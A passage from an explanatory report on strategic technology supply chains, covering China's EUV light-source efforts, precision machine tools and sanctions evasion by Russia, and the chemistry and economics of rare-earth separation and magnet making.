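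According to Tom's Hardware, Lin's team has turned 3.42 percent of a laser's energy into usable EUV light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5 percent. Another group, led by Zhao Yongpeng in Harbin, combines a laser with an electrical discharge and has reached around 100 watts of EUV, compared with about 600 watts for ASML.

The efficiency gap is the smaller of the two. A laser about 60 percent more powerful would compensate, though it would also produce more heat and probably more debris. But the two results come from different laboratories using different methods, so they do not show that China has one source with both the higher efficiency and the higher power.

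A rough calculation shows what the missing power means for a factory. As in the earlier mirror example, assume that an ASML machine with a 600-watt source spends 10 seconds exposing each wafer and 6 seconds on everything else:

**seconds per wafer ≈ 6 + 10 × (600 / source power in watts)**

For a 250-watt source, this calculation gives 30 seconds per wafer, or 120 wafers an hour, close to the 125 that ASML achieved at that power. A 100-watt source would allow about 55 an hour. That would be far too slow for a competitive market, but a government might accept it if the machine ran reliably. The calculation assumes mirrors and a wafer stage as good as ASML's, which China does not have.

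In the autumn of 2026 a young Shanghai company, Langdao Silex, exhibited an EUV light source that it said contained 90 percent Chinese parts. The company's product page lists more than 15 watts of output and 100 hours of continuous running, only about four days, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026). At 15 watts the formula gives about nine wafers an hour. Staff at the exhibition thought mass production was three to five years away.

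Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspected that China was publicising prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its restrictions were pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed out that state-funded projects also need results to show. Both motives are plausible and would lead Chinese researchers to advertise success early, but they explain the publicity around the Shenzhen prototype less well, because it became public through a leak.

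The forecasts differ partly because they predict different milestones. China could make a few working chips with EUV by 2030 and still have no commercially useful machine in 2036. ASML took 13 years to get from its first prototypes to phones with EUV-made chips. Counting from early 2025, the same interval would end in 2038, and an interval half as long would end in 2031. Chinese engineers know which approach worked and can skip some of ASML's mistakes, but ASML had Zeiss and could buy parts from anywhere.

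### Delay at the frontier and a protected market at home

The refusal to sell EUV machines has kept Chinese chipmakers from using them during the seven years their competitors have used them in mass production. An EUV machine delivered in 2019 would have let SMIC start learning about its masks, resists and faults, and would have given Chinese engineers a complete system to study. Instead, SMIC has had to rely on DUV, which requires more steps and gives lower yields. The controls must account for a good part of China's lag, though not all of it, since China would probably have needed years to master EUV even with ASML's help.

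The controls have also helped Chinese toolmakers by giving them customers. As long as chipmakers could buy ASML's machines, they had little reason to use inferior domestic ones, however much the state spent on developing them. Tom's Hardware cites industry figures showing that the domestic share of Chinese factories' equipment purchases rose from about 10 percent to 35 percent in the three years to 2025. China now requires new factory capacity to use at least 50 percent domestic equipment. According to Stanciuc, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that further limits would only make Chinese rivals develop their machines faster. Dassen has an obvious interest in saying so, but the purchasing figures support his argument.

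It is harder to tell how much of this the controls caused. CSIS notes that China had made domestic lithography a national priority long before the American restrictions. But the timing of the newer efforts suggests a response to the controls, since the recruitment drive began in the year the EUV licence lapsed and Aishengna appeared a month after Japan's rules took effect. Despite these efforts, in March 2026 SMIC's co-founder and the heads of three other Chinese chip companies described the country's equipment industry as "small, fragmented, and weak".

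Localisation has gone much faster in etching and deposition equipment, where domestic suppliers have more than 40 percent of the Chinese market, than in lithography, where they have only 18 percent, mostly in older types and machines for chip packaging. Lithography is probably harder to copy, but Chinese factories also had less need for domestic machines because they could still buy many of ASML's DUV machines. The MATCH Act would end those purchases and could therefore increase Aishengna's orders more than all the earlier rules did. But it would also block exports of foreign parts to Chinese toolmakers, and Aishengna cannot yet build its machines without parts from Japan.

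## Precision machine tools: accuracy, controllers and machines that make machines

Jet engines and lithography machines both contain metal parts that only very accurate machine tools can cut. Machine tools mill, turn, drill or grind metal, usually under the control of a computer program (computer numerical control, or CNC). Many companies make basic machine tools, but far fewer can make one that stays accurate to a few micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) for years while cutting large, curved parts.

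### Five axes and what accuracy means

A simple milling machine moves the cutter or the workpiece along three straight axes. A five-axis machine adds two rotations, so the cutter can approach a curved surface from almost any angle. It can finish an engine part or a ship's propeller without a worker unclamping the piece and turning it over, which would add error each time. The most capable machines move all five axes at once, and CIC's *China’s CNC Machine Tool Industry Report* defines a five-axis machine by this ability.

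Positioning error is the difference between where the program sends the tool and where the tool arrives. Repeatability is the spread of the results when the machine goes to the same place many times. A machine that is told to move 500 mm and stops at 500.008 mm every time, give or take a micrometre, has a large positioning error but good repeatability. Its maker can correct the error by making the controller aim 8 micrometres short. If the machine stopped anywhere between 499.992 and 500.008 mm, no fixed correction would help.

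For large parts, buyers also need to know the error across the whole working volume. A carriage on a straight axis can stop in the wrong place, drift sideways or vertically, and tilt in three directions, which makes six errors. Three axes have eighteen, and the angles between them, which are never exactly 90 degrees, add three more. On a five-axis machine, the two rotary axes add further errors. A machine may therefore be almost perfectly accurate in the middle of its table but off by tens of micrometres in a corner.

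### The parts that set the accuracy

A heavy casting, usually iron, supports the rest of the machine and absorbs vibration. A fresh casting contains internal stresses that relax over months and bend it slightly, so makers age or heat-treat it before the final machining. The carriages slide along guideways, and any waviness in these rails is transferred to the workpiece. Ball screws, which have steel balls rolling between the screw and its nut, turn the motors' rotation into straight movement. Bearings support the screws and the spindle, the rotating shaft that holds the cutter in a milling machine. A wobbling spindle degrades the machined surface even if the carriages move accurately.

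Friction warms the screws, and steel expands by about 12 millionths of its length for each kelvin. For a screw one metre long that warms by 1 K:

**1 m × 0.000012 per K × 1 K = 12 micrometres**

A machine that works out its position from the screw's rotation would miss by up to that amount at the far end. Many accurate machines therefore have an encoder that reads the carriage's position from a finely marked scale beside the guideway. But that encoder cannot detect tilt. If a slight bend in the guideway tips the carriage by 10 microradians (a hundredth of a millimetre per metre), a tool half a metre above the scale moves by:

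**0.5 m × 0.00001 = 5 micrometres**

The encoder's reading would still be correct.

The numerical controller reads the program, calculates how each motor has to move and compares the encoder readings with the intended positions thousands of times a second. On a five-axis machine, tilting the head swings the tip of the tool away from the surface, so the controller has to move the straight axes at the same time to keep the tip in place. At 100 millimetres a second, an axis that responds a millisecond late is a tenth of a millimetre behind, twenty times the error from the tilt above.

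### Correction tables and the problem of the first accurate machine

Makers correct some of a machine's errors through its controller instead of removing them mechanically. They measure the finished machine with a laser at many points and store the errors in the controller, which then offsets them. A newcomer can buy the laser and do the same within days.

Heat and wear are harder to correct. The screw warms unevenly, the casting bends when one side is warmer than the other, and the spindle lengthens as it runs. Makers fit temperature sensors and calculate corrections from the readings, but they need measurements from many jobs, speeds and workshops to know how the machine will respond. Wear takes years to appear. A company with thousands of machines in use learns about it from repairs and complaints, much as engine makers learn from blades returned for overhaul.

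A newcomer also needs accurate machines to make accurate machines. A grinder whose guideways are slightly curved will grind a curve into the guideways of the next machine, and an error in a grinder's screw will reappear in the screws it grinds. The best suppliers can use their own products to make better ones, while a country under export controls may have to start with worse equipment.

Careful measurement and handwork offer a slow way out of this circle, because they can make a part more accurate than the machine that cut it. Nineteenth-century engineers made flat surfaces without having a flat surface to copy. They scraped three metal plates until each matched the other two. Two plates can match if one bulges and the other is hollow, but three can all match only if they are flat. Skilled workers still scrape the guideways of some high-end machines, removing a few micrometres at a time.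 A newcomer can do this too, but it takes time and trained workers, who are scarce.

### The Toshiba–Kongsberg case

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export restrictions through an informal committee called CoCom. It barred sales of milling machines with more than two axes to the Soviet bloc. In 1981 the Soviet Union nevertheless ordered four nine-axis machines for cutting ship propellers from Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes each machine as two storeys high, more than 220 tonnes in weight and able to shape propellers 30 feet across. The four cost $17.4 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the controllers and the software for designing propellers.

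The exporters told the Japanese authorities that they were selling a two-axis model to improve a Leningrad power utility. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the companies downgraded the machines before shipping them in 1983, and Kongsberg's employees restored them in Leningrad. Four smaller five-axis machines, disguised as drilling machines, followed in a second order worth $10.7 million.

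The Soviet Union got training as well as equipment. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) reports that Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips in eighteen months to install the machines, and that Soviet engineers went to Japan four times. The contract included five years of service and spare parts. Kazuo Kumagai, who had run the Moscow office of the trading company that arranged the deal, said that Soviet technicians watched the installation by day and repeated it nearby at night.

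Japanese officials said Kumagai revealed the sale in a letter to CoCom, while Pentagon officials said they had worked it out from a series of clues. American intelligence had evidence by mid-1986, according to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's account. Japan rejected American warnings twice that year and admitted the violation only after the American press reported it in 1987.

American officials blamed the machines for making Soviet submarines much harder to hear. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to compensate. King's College London records damage estimates ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion, so the figures are little more than guesses.

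The main doubt is about timing. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale* quotes the Japanese defence critic Hideo Aoki, who pointed out that Soviet submarines had become quieter from about 1980. The Victor III class, in service since the late 1970s, had already surprised the US Navy. Kumagai said the machines were not ready for use until the autumn of 1984, by which time the first new Sierra and Akula submarines had been in the water for months. The American naval analyst Norman Polmar therefore thought it "highly unlikely" that the machines had made those submarines quieter, though he expected them to help the Soviet Union make good propellers faster and more cheaply. The timing is not conclusive, because a shipyard can change a propeller after launch and King's College London dates the installation of two of the machines to the end of 1983.

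Toshiba's own investigation found that its workers had seen French propeller-milling machines in the Soviet Union in 1983. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, American officials replied that the submarines became silent only after the Toshiba machines arrived, but the Victor III is a counterexample. Both sides had something to gain. Toshiba wanted to protect $2.3 billion of American sales, and the CIA officer wrote that many people in the Defense Department used and leaked the intelligence to argue for more spending on submarines. The machines probably improved later Soviet propellers, but much of the quietening came from better mountings for engines and pumps, which did not depend on the machines.

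After the scandal, Norway ended all support for the controllers and Japan banned Toshiba Machine from servicing equipment in the Soviet bloc. By then the Soviet Union had had several years to learn to use the equipment.

### Russia's machine tools since 2022

Before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia imported 70 to 90 percent of its CNC machines, according to a Ukrainian research group cited in Ukrainska Pravda's *Europe and China have sold Russia US$18 billion worth of machines* (2025). After the invasion, the United States, the European Union, Japan and others tightened their export restrictions. German equipment, once 15 to 20 percent of the Russian market, almost disappeared, and Japanese and South Korean sales fell similarly, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia talks self-reliance*.

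China's share of Russia's foreign machine tools rose from 20 percent before the invasion to 62 percent at the end of 2022 and 71 percent in 2024, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russian Machine Tool Industry* (2025). Imports from India grew 27.5-fold from 2020 to 2024, but only to 55 million dollars.

The total value of the trade is uncertain. Ukrainska Pravda's headline figure is 18.2 billion dollars for machines, components and consumables from January 2023 to July 2024. But the same article reports that China supplied 62 percent, worth 2.6 billion, which implies a total of about 4.2 billion. The figures for Taiwan and South Korea imply the same total, so the 18.2 billion figure must include something else or be wrong.

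Customs data on one group of machine-tool parts show that China did not fill the gap immediately. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Machine Tools Serve as Russia’s Safety Net* reports that Russia's imports of these parts fell from 106 million dollars in 2021 to 57 million in 2022, then recovered to 76 million in the first eleven months of 2023. China's exports of the parts to Russia barely changed in 2022 but quadrupled in 2023. Russia therefore had a shortage for about a year, and at the end of 2023 it was still buying less than before the war.

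Western and Japanese equipment also kept reaching Russia by other routes. The Washington research group C4ADS (2024) found that brokers in third countries and the Russian subsidiaries of toolmakers that had supposedly left were supplying Russian arms contractors. Militarnyi's *Moscow Acquires Used CNC Machines from China for Arms Production* reports that Russia was buying second-hand Japanese machines from China, citing one built in 2001.

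Foreign controllers often reach Russia inside Chinese machines. A Chinese factory can legally buy a controller from Siemens of Germany or Fanuc of Japan, install it and sell the finished machine as a Chinese product. According to UNITED24 Media's *Siemens and Fanuc Left Russia*, both companies have been reluctant to restrict these sales because China is a large market. Many of the machines that Priminer, a German-Chinese company, supplied to Russia had Siemens controllers, according to The Insider's *German firm Priminer supplied CNC machines to Russian arms manufacturers despite sanctions* (2026), which cites the German newspaper *Die Zeit*. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s War Machine Has a Western Technology Problem China Still Can’t Solve* reports that a Chinese company under European sanctions since 2024 exhibited a machine with a Fanuc controller at a Moscow trade fair in 2026. Nobody has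 established how the company got the controller, and Fanuc has said that it tries to keep its products out of Russia.

Russian factories want these controllers partly because they already use them. According to Ukrainian military intelligence, cited in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia increases imports of machine tools*, the factories' staff know how to use the controllers, and most of their programs for making parts were written for them. A factory that switched to an unfamiliar controller would have to convert its programs and test them again.

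Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, campaigners and media, who want tighter sanctions and so have reason to emphasise the Western parts in Russian factories. However, the shift to Chinese suppliers also appears in Chinese customs data.

Sanctions on Russia helped its toolmakers less than sanctions on China helped Chinese lithography companies. The arms maker Kalashnikov started developing machine tools, but a spokesperson for the state arms group Rostec complained of pressure from cheaper Chinese, Indian and Turkish imports and said manufacturers needed large, steady orders. The sanctions removed Western competitors without giving Russian companies a protected market. Russia now depends heavily on China instead. Deryugina and Shepotylo (2026), in *China's Support for Russia*, call that dependence "existential" and urge the European Union to put pressure on China as well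 as Russia.

### Machines already on the factory floor

A machine tool can work for decades, so installed machines can keep running after a ban on new sales. Suppose a country has 1,000 machines that last 20 years on average and wear out at an even rate. Without replacements, it loses 50 a year and still has 850 after three years. But if a war requires 2,000, the country is 1,150 short. The ban does the most damage to a buyer that needs to expand, as Russia did.

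Spare parts and repairs give the supplier some leverage after the sale, but it is weak. Yurchenko (2026), in *Investigation*, used leaked documents to describe Galika-Service, the Russian branch of a Swiss-linked group, which maintained Swiss, German and Swedish machines throughout the war. It had contracts worth nearly 3 million dollars with 87 Russian companies, 51 of them in the defence sector. The average contract was worth about 34,000 dollars, far less than a new five-axis machine. Customs officers will struggle to find small parts in such modest quantities, and many bearings and seals fit several makes of machine.

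Allen Maggard of C4ADS told Yurchenko that the European Union should concentrate on the consumables that keep these machines running. That would probably raise costs and idle some machines, but it could not have as quick an effect as ending ASML's support for an EUV machine, which needs parts that nobody else makes.

### Relocation sensors and remote locks

Some makers build controls into their machines. The Japanese company Yamazaki Mazak fits detectors that require a new passcode each time a customer installs or moves a machine, according to IndustryWeek's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility, Export Compliance*. Without the code, the machine will not run. The aim is to prevent a lawful buyer from reselling the machine to a prohibited buyer.

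A patent application from Mazak by Mizukado, Hasegawa and colleagues describes one such detector. A sensor records how far the machine has rotated, and the detector registers a move if the largest angle exceeds a set limit, because a truck carrying a machine to another factory will almost always turn a corner. A notice in the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) warns that other systems respond to strong vibration. DMG MORI, a large German-Japanese maker, equips all its machines with satellite-based location devices, according to its *Export control*.

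A relocation lock acts only when a machine is moved, so it would not have affected equipment that Russian factories bought legally and installed before 2022. Older machines have no lock, and a dealer who still has access to passcodes can unlock newer ones. Skilled engineers might also replace the locked controller, but they would lose the stored correction tables and have to measure the machine's errors again, so the new owner may still end up with a less accurate machine.

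A maker could go further and require a new code every few months, or keep the ability to stop a machine over the internet. Either would give the maker continuing power over customers who never moved the machine, although a factory could avoid an internet command by staying offline. But law-abiding buyers would also have to trust the maker and its government for the life of the machine. Mazak acknowledged that even its relocation detectors might put off some customers. If Chinese machines without locks become good enough, more buyers will be able to buy those instead.

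### How far China has come

China dominates ordinary machine tools and has become a strong exporter. Jiemian News' *From Istanbul to Shanghai, buyers chase China's machine tool boom* puts China's 2025 machine-tool exports at 23.18 billion dollars, up 6.7 percent, and quotes an estimate that Chinese machines can now meet about 90 percent of market demand. That includes most basic and mid-range work. At the high end, especially in high-precision finishing, European, Japanese and American companies still have about 70 percent of the world market.

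China still depends on imports for high-end machine tools. All About Industries reported in 2025 that only about 20 percent of the high-quality CNC equipment China used was made there, and that state media expected the share to reach 60 percent by 2030. In *Was MIC25 Successful* (2025), Rhodium Group also judged China highly dependent on foreign suppliers for high-end machines. CIC notes that China has no official standard for what counts as high-end, so these percentages are rough.

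Chinese companies now supply five-axis machines too. In 2024 a Chinese company was the leading supplier to China's aviation and aerospace industry, though it had only 11.6 percent of that market. It ranked fifth in China's five-axis market as a whole, behind two Chinese and two foreign competitors.

Oturn Machinery's *Why High-End Chinese CNC Machines are Reshaping the Global Supply Chain*, a Chinese vendor's sales material, gives a positioning accuracy of 2 to 3 micrometres for high-end Chinese machines and 1 to 2 for premium European and Japanese ones. It puts the price of a Chinese five-axis machine at 180,000 to 250,000 dollars, about half that of its rivals, and the delivery time at a third of theirs. Warming a one-metre screw by one kelvin causes an error several times larger than the accuracy gap, so a buyer would learn more from how the machine performs at the end of a hot shift,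 or after five years, than from its accuracy when new.

China's position also varies by component. Its foundries can make the large castings, and its suppliers make screws, guideways and bearings for ordinary machines. High-end machines more often use imported encoders, bearings and controllers. Even Oturn offers Siemens and Fanuc controllers alongside Chinese ones. On 26 October 2026, Ukrainian intelligence listed 30 foreign-made items at Russian arms plants. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukrainian intelligence says Russia’s missile makers use gear from seven countries* that 17 of them came from outside China and that the Chinese machines used European, Japanese and Taiwanese parts.

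Germany and Japan could therefore still hurt Chinese makers of high-end machines by refusing to sell them controllers. But a refusal would also give Huazhong CNC, a controller maker in Wuhan, the customers it needs to improve its product, and existing Chinese machines would keep running with the controllers they already have.

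## Rare earths: why ores are common but separation and magnet making are concentrated

The motors that move a machine tool's axes usually contain rare-earth magnets, and so does the wafer stage of an EUV machine. China is the dominant supplier of rare earths, whereas it is still a buyer trying to catch up in engines, lithography and high-end machine tools. Its share of world rare-earth production rises from mining to magnet making.

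### Seventeen elements, four of them valuable

The rare earths are seventeen metals: scandium, yttrium and the fifteen lanthanides, the elements from lanthanum to lutetium. Promethium is radioactive and has no ore. Most of the others are not especially rare, and the Earth's crust contains about as much cerium as copper. But they seldom occur in deposits rich enough to mine, and they always occur together. *Rare Earth Elements*, a 2026 survey by the International Energy Agency, puts known reserves at more than 90 million tonnes, about half of them in China and most of the rest in Brazil, India and Australia.

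Chemists divide rare earths into light ones, such as lanthanum, cerium, praseodymium and neodymium, and heavy ones, such as terbium and dysprosium. Gadolinium is a borderline case. Yttrium has light atoms but counts as heavy because its ions are about the same size as those of the heavy rare earths and it occurs in the same ores.

Neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium make up about half of the rare earth tonnage sold but 96 percent of the value of a market worth roughly 6.4 billion dollars a year. In 2025 a kilogram of neodymium oxide cost about 73 dollars and a kilogram of lanthanum oxide about 1 dollar, according to Sanderson (2026), *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*. The four valuable elements go into neodymium-iron-boron magnets, which Japanese and American researchers announced in 1983. These are among the strongest permanent magnets in industrial use, so motors with them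 can be smaller and lighter. Neodymium and praseodymium are the main magnetic ingredients, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps the magnet from losing its strength when hot. An electric car's motor needs 2 to 4 kilograms of magnet.

### From ore to a mixed concentrate

Most light rare earths come from two hard minerals, bastnaesite and monazite. Mines crush and grind the rock, then concentrate the mineral by flotation, magnetic separation or gravity. Chemical plants break the concentrate down with acid or alkali, dissolve the rare earths and remove impurities. Thorium and uranium from the ore end up in the waste. The IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025) notes that few countries can manage this waste safely.

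Heavy rare earths come mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar, where weathered granite has left the ions loosely attached to clay particles. Miners pump ammonium sulphate solution into the hillside to displace the ions, then collect the liquid that drains out, so they need no crushing plant. This is cheap and produces little radioactive waste, but solution that escapes can contaminate groundwater for years.

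Both routes end in a compound that still contains all the rare earths in the deposit.

### How solvent extraction works

Rare earths are hard to separate because their ions normally carry the same charge and shrink only slightly from one element to the next. Almost any reaction that works on one therefore also works on its neighbours. Solvent extraction uses the small difference in size.

The plant dissolves the mixture in acid and stirs it with an oily liquid, typically kerosene containing a chemical that binds rare-earth ions. The usual chemicals bind heavier elements slightly more strongly, so when the stirring stops, the oil rises to the top with a little more of the heavier element, leaving a little more of the lighter one in the acid.

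The separation factor, β, measures how selective this is. For a heavier element A and a lighter element B:

**β = (A in oil ÷ A in water) ÷ (B in oil ÷ B in water)**

If β is 1.5, a single contact can turn an equal mix of A and B into an oil layer with about 55 percent A and a water layer with about 55 percent B. The plant repeats the contact in a long row of tanks, with the oil flowing one way and the water the other. Fresh oil enters at one end and removes the last of A from the water leaving there. At the other end, a washing solution removes the last of B from the oil before it leaves. Strong acid then releases A from the oil, and the plant reuses the oil.

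Each ideal stage multiplies the ratio of A to B by β at most, which gives the minimum number of stages:

**minimum stages = ln(ratio of A to B in product A × ratio of B to A in product B) ÷ ln β**

Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 kilograms of each element and wants both at 99.9 percent purity. Each product will contain 999 kilograms of the right element and 1 kilogram of the wrong one, so both ratios are 999. Multiplying the ratios gives about 998,000, whose natural logarithm is 13.8. With β at 1.5, the plant needs 13.8 ÷ 0.405, or about 34 ideal stages. With β at 2, it needs 13.8 ÷ 0.693, or about 20.

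A small drop in the separation factor, β, sharply increases the impurity in the products. If the acidity drifts and β falls from 1.5 to 1.4, the same 34 stages leave about 0.33 percent impurity in each product instead of 0.1 percent. The plant would need 41 stages to restore 99.9 percent purity.

### Why real plants need hundreds of stages

The formula gives the number of stages for a plant that recirculates everything and draws off no product. Once operators draw off product, they need more stages, or more liquid in circulation, which uses more acid and alkali. Real tanks also perform less well than ideal ones, because the liquids may not mix long enough to reach equilibrium and some droplets leave with the wrong liquid when the two separate.

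A plant also has more than two elements to separate. Five products require four splits, so at 70 real stages per split the plant would have 280 stages. *A critical review on solvent extraction of rare earths from aqueous solutions* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) says that plants may use up to hundreds of stages. Separating the heavy elements can take up to 40 times as many stages as separating the light ones, according to the IEA. Companies avoid unnecessary splits. Neodymium and praseodymium are neighbours in the periodic table, and magnet makers can use either, so refiners usually sell them as a mixture.

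The separation factor, β, changes with acidity, concentration and the other elements present, so designers cannot simply look it up and apply the formula, and a plant that changes its ore needs new measurements. Srivastava, Werner and Honaker (2023), in *Design of Multi-Stage Solvent Extraction Process for Separation of Rare Earth Elements*, attribute the difficulty of choosing the number of stages to low separation factors and complicated equilibrium chemistry. Once a plant is running, engineers can compare impurities in neighbouring tanks to see how well each pair is working, a method described in *Adjacent stage impurity ratio in rare earth countercurrent extraction process* (2013). But a long row of tanks can take weeks to settle after an adjustment, so engineers learn slowly from their mistakes.

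### From oxide to magnet

The separated elements leave the plant as oxides. Refiners make light rare-earth metals by passing an electric current through the oxide in a cell of molten salt. Electricity is one of their largest costs, and Chinese firms do not share the designs of the most efficient cells. Heavy rare-earth metals usually require a reaction with calcium in a vacuum furnace.

The magnet maker melts the rare earth metal with iron and boron and pours it onto a cold spinning wheel, where it freezes into thin flakes. This "strip casting" gives the alloy a fine, even structure. Mills then grind the flakes to grains a few micrometres across, which react readily with oxygen and can catch fire. A press compacts the powder in a strong magnetic field so that the grains all point the same way. A furnace fuses the grains without fully melting them, a process called sintering. If the furnace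 is too cool, the magnet stays porous, and if it is too hot, the grains grow and the magnet loses its strength more easily. The maker then cuts the block, coats it against rust and magnetises it.

For motors that run hot, many makers also coat the magnet with dysprosium or terbium and heat it again. The heavy element seeps along the boundaries between grains, where a magnet starts to lose its strength. This process, called grain boundary diffusion, uses much less of the heavy element than mixing it into the whole alloy.

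### China's share at each stage

In 2024 China mined about 60 percent and refined 91 percent of the world's supply of the four magnet rare earths, and it made 94 percent of sintered magnets, according to the IEA. For all rare earths, Sanderson cites an American government estimate that China mined 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes in 2025, or 69 percent.

The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) reports that China's share of refining fell from over 90 percent in 2023 to 85 percent in 2025 because of new American plants and higher output in Malaysia. BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), a summary of the same data by a Bank of Finland research institute, gives 84 percent and specifies that the figure covers the four magnet elements. The earlier 91 percent and the new 85 percent therefore appear to measure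 the same thing a year apart, and the fall is real. Another passage in the IEA's 2026 outlook still puts China's share of rare earth refining at "over 90%", but that figure is part of a general point about several minerals and may rest on older data.

### Closures abroad and support at home

The rare earth industry is older than China's lead in it. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Trends and progress of the theory of countercurrent extraction*, write that Germany made 95 percent of the world's rare earths before 1950 and that the United States then developed a method that gave much purer products. Chinese chemists began working on solvent extraction in the 1950s. In the 1970s Xu Guangxian of Peking University and colleagues worked out how to calculate the best design for a row of tanks, which had previously taken much trial and error. Their theory helped China expand quickly, but they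 published it, so it cannot explain why other countries stayed behind.

The Western industry shrank while China's grew. The Mountain Pass mine in California, once the world's main source of rare earths, stopped separating them in 1998 after repeated wastewater leaks. It stopped mining in 2002, after Chinese competition had driven prices down. General Motors sold its magnet business, Magnequench, in 1995 to a group that included Chinese state-linked companies, and the new owners later moved production to China.

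Chinese producers had lower costs partly because they did not pay for much of the environmental damage they caused. Illegal mines were common, and the authorities did not crack down seriously until about 2010. The state also provided cheap energy, land and research grants. Even now, breaking down and leaching ore costs 2.5 to 10 times as much outside China, according to the IEA, because of stricter environmental rules, more expensive chemicals and energy, and radioactive waste.

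Chinese tax rules favour magnet makers in China. Rare-earth prices there include 13 percent value-added tax, which a company can reclaim if it exports magnets but not if it exports oxide or metal. A foreign magnet maker that buys Chinese material therefore pays at least 13 percent more for it. Since rare earths are about 40 percent of a magnet's cost, this alone makes the foreign magnet about 5 percent more expensive. Sanderson reports that some foreign magnet makers set up in China in the 2010s.

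### Quotas and the risk of low prices

China began limiting rare-earth mining by quota in 2006 and later added quotas for separation. It also merged the industry into fewer and fewer companies. Since 2024 only two state-owned groups have been eligible for quotas, one mainly for light rare earths and the other mainly for heavy. In 2025 the government extended the quotas to imported ore and stopped publishing the totals.

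The quotas give Beijing a strong influence over prices worldwide, because foreign contracts usually follow Chinese prices. A new refinery producing 5,000 tonnes a year would cost 1 billion dollars to build, at the IEA's typical figure of 200,000 dollars per tonne of capacity. If it spent 55 dollars to produce each kilogram and sold it for 75, it would earn 100 million dollars a year and recover its investment in ten years. If the price fell by a fifth, to 60 dollars, it would earn 25 million dollars a year and take forty years to recover its investment.

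Sanderson says that higher Chinese quotas in 2023 and 2024 helped push prices down and hurt foreign projects. The quotas also gave China's own magnet makers cheaper material, so they are not proof that Beijing meant to bankrupt anyone. But investors may stay away simply because Beijing could do so. They have no futures market to hedge against falling prices, and the world market is so small that even a few new refineries could depress the price.

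### Equipment, export bans and missing data

Newcomers also need equipment for making metals, alloys and magnets, which outside China can cost 5 to 12 times as much and often takes two to three times as long to arrive. The few manufacturers there mostly build it for other industries and have to adapt it. Only one supplier outside China makes the equipment for grain boundary diffusion, and patents cover much of the process. The IEA estimates that refineries outside China cost from 20 percent to more than 150 percent more to build, and on average about 50 percent more to run.

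China has restricted exports of processing technology since at least 2002. Rules announced in December 2023 cover nearly every stage, from leaching clay to coating magnets. They keep foreign companies from hiring a Chinese firm to build a plant. They also create customers for equipment makers elsewhere, much as lithography export controls created customers for Chinese toolmakers.

Newcomers lack some information that only working plants have. The IEA lists measurements of how different ores behave in solvent extraction, rules of thumb for running sintering furnaces, and experience in cutting magnets quickly and accurately. Companies outside China can already buy suitable cutting machines but have not learned to get the same results from them. The laser builders had similar trouble with undocumented details, though a refinery could write down its measurements and chooses not to publish them.

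### Cost or skill?

Japan's experience suggests that cost matters more than know-how. Japanese companies made nearly half of the world's sintered magnets in 2005 and only about 5 percent in 2024, yet they still make some of the most advanced ones. Separation plants also operate in Malaysia, France, Estonia and the United States, and China's share of refining fell by several percentage points as soon as some of them raised production. Only ASML has ever built a commercial EUV machine, whereas several countries have separated rare earths and made magnets, and some stopped because it was unprofitable.

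Skill matters more for the heavy elements. Until 2025 hardly anyone outside China separated dysprosium on a commercial scale, and a beginner can make many mistakes in running the long rows of tanks. Cost was the original problem, but after the closures skill became one too. Sanderson writes that companies outside China have lost expertise in making alloys, processing powder and sintering, and they will have to relearn it, as the Americans had to relearn how to make Fogbank.

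Final customers could easily have paid enough to keep more of the industry in business. The IEA calculates that tripling rare-earth prices would raise the cost of a car by only 0.1 percent. But a magnet maker that paid three times as much for its material would lose orders to competitors that did not, and carmakers had little reason to pay extra as long as supply seemed secure.

### The surplus of cerium and lanthanum

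A mine cannot produce only the most valuable rare earths. In a typical bastnaesite ore, cerium makes up 49 percent of the rare earths and lanthanum 33 percent, while the more valuable neodymium and praseodymium together make up about 16 percent. So each kilogram of neodymium and praseodymium comes with about five kilograms of cerium and lanthanum. Cerium and lanthanum are 82 percent of the output but would bring in only about 6 percent of the revenue at 2025 prices, assuming praseodymium sold for as much as neodymium and cerium for as little as lanthanum.

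Cerium polishes glass and, like lanthanum, goes into catalysts, but these uses do not grow with demand for magnets. Mining enough bastnaesite for another 10,000 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium would also produce some 50,000 tonnes of cerium and lanthanum. Refiners can leave much of the cerium undissolved by roasting the ore first, which saves chemicals but does not create demand for the cerium. Sales of the magnet elements then have to cover nearly all of the operation's costs. China has the same surplus and exports much of it, but its large glass, catalyst and chemical industries give its refiners more nearby customers than a new plant abroad would have.

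### China's dependence on Myanmar

A mine would have to produce more than 3,000 tonnes of mixed rare earths from bastnaesite to get one tonne of dysprosium. China therefore relies on clays for dysprosium and other heavy rare earths, but it has depleted its own deposits and closed most of the mines because of pollution and illegal digging. Much of the mining, and the damage it causes, has moved across the border to Kachin State in northern Myanmar. Myanmar mined over 40 percent of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024, according to the IEA, and nearly all of it went to China for separation.

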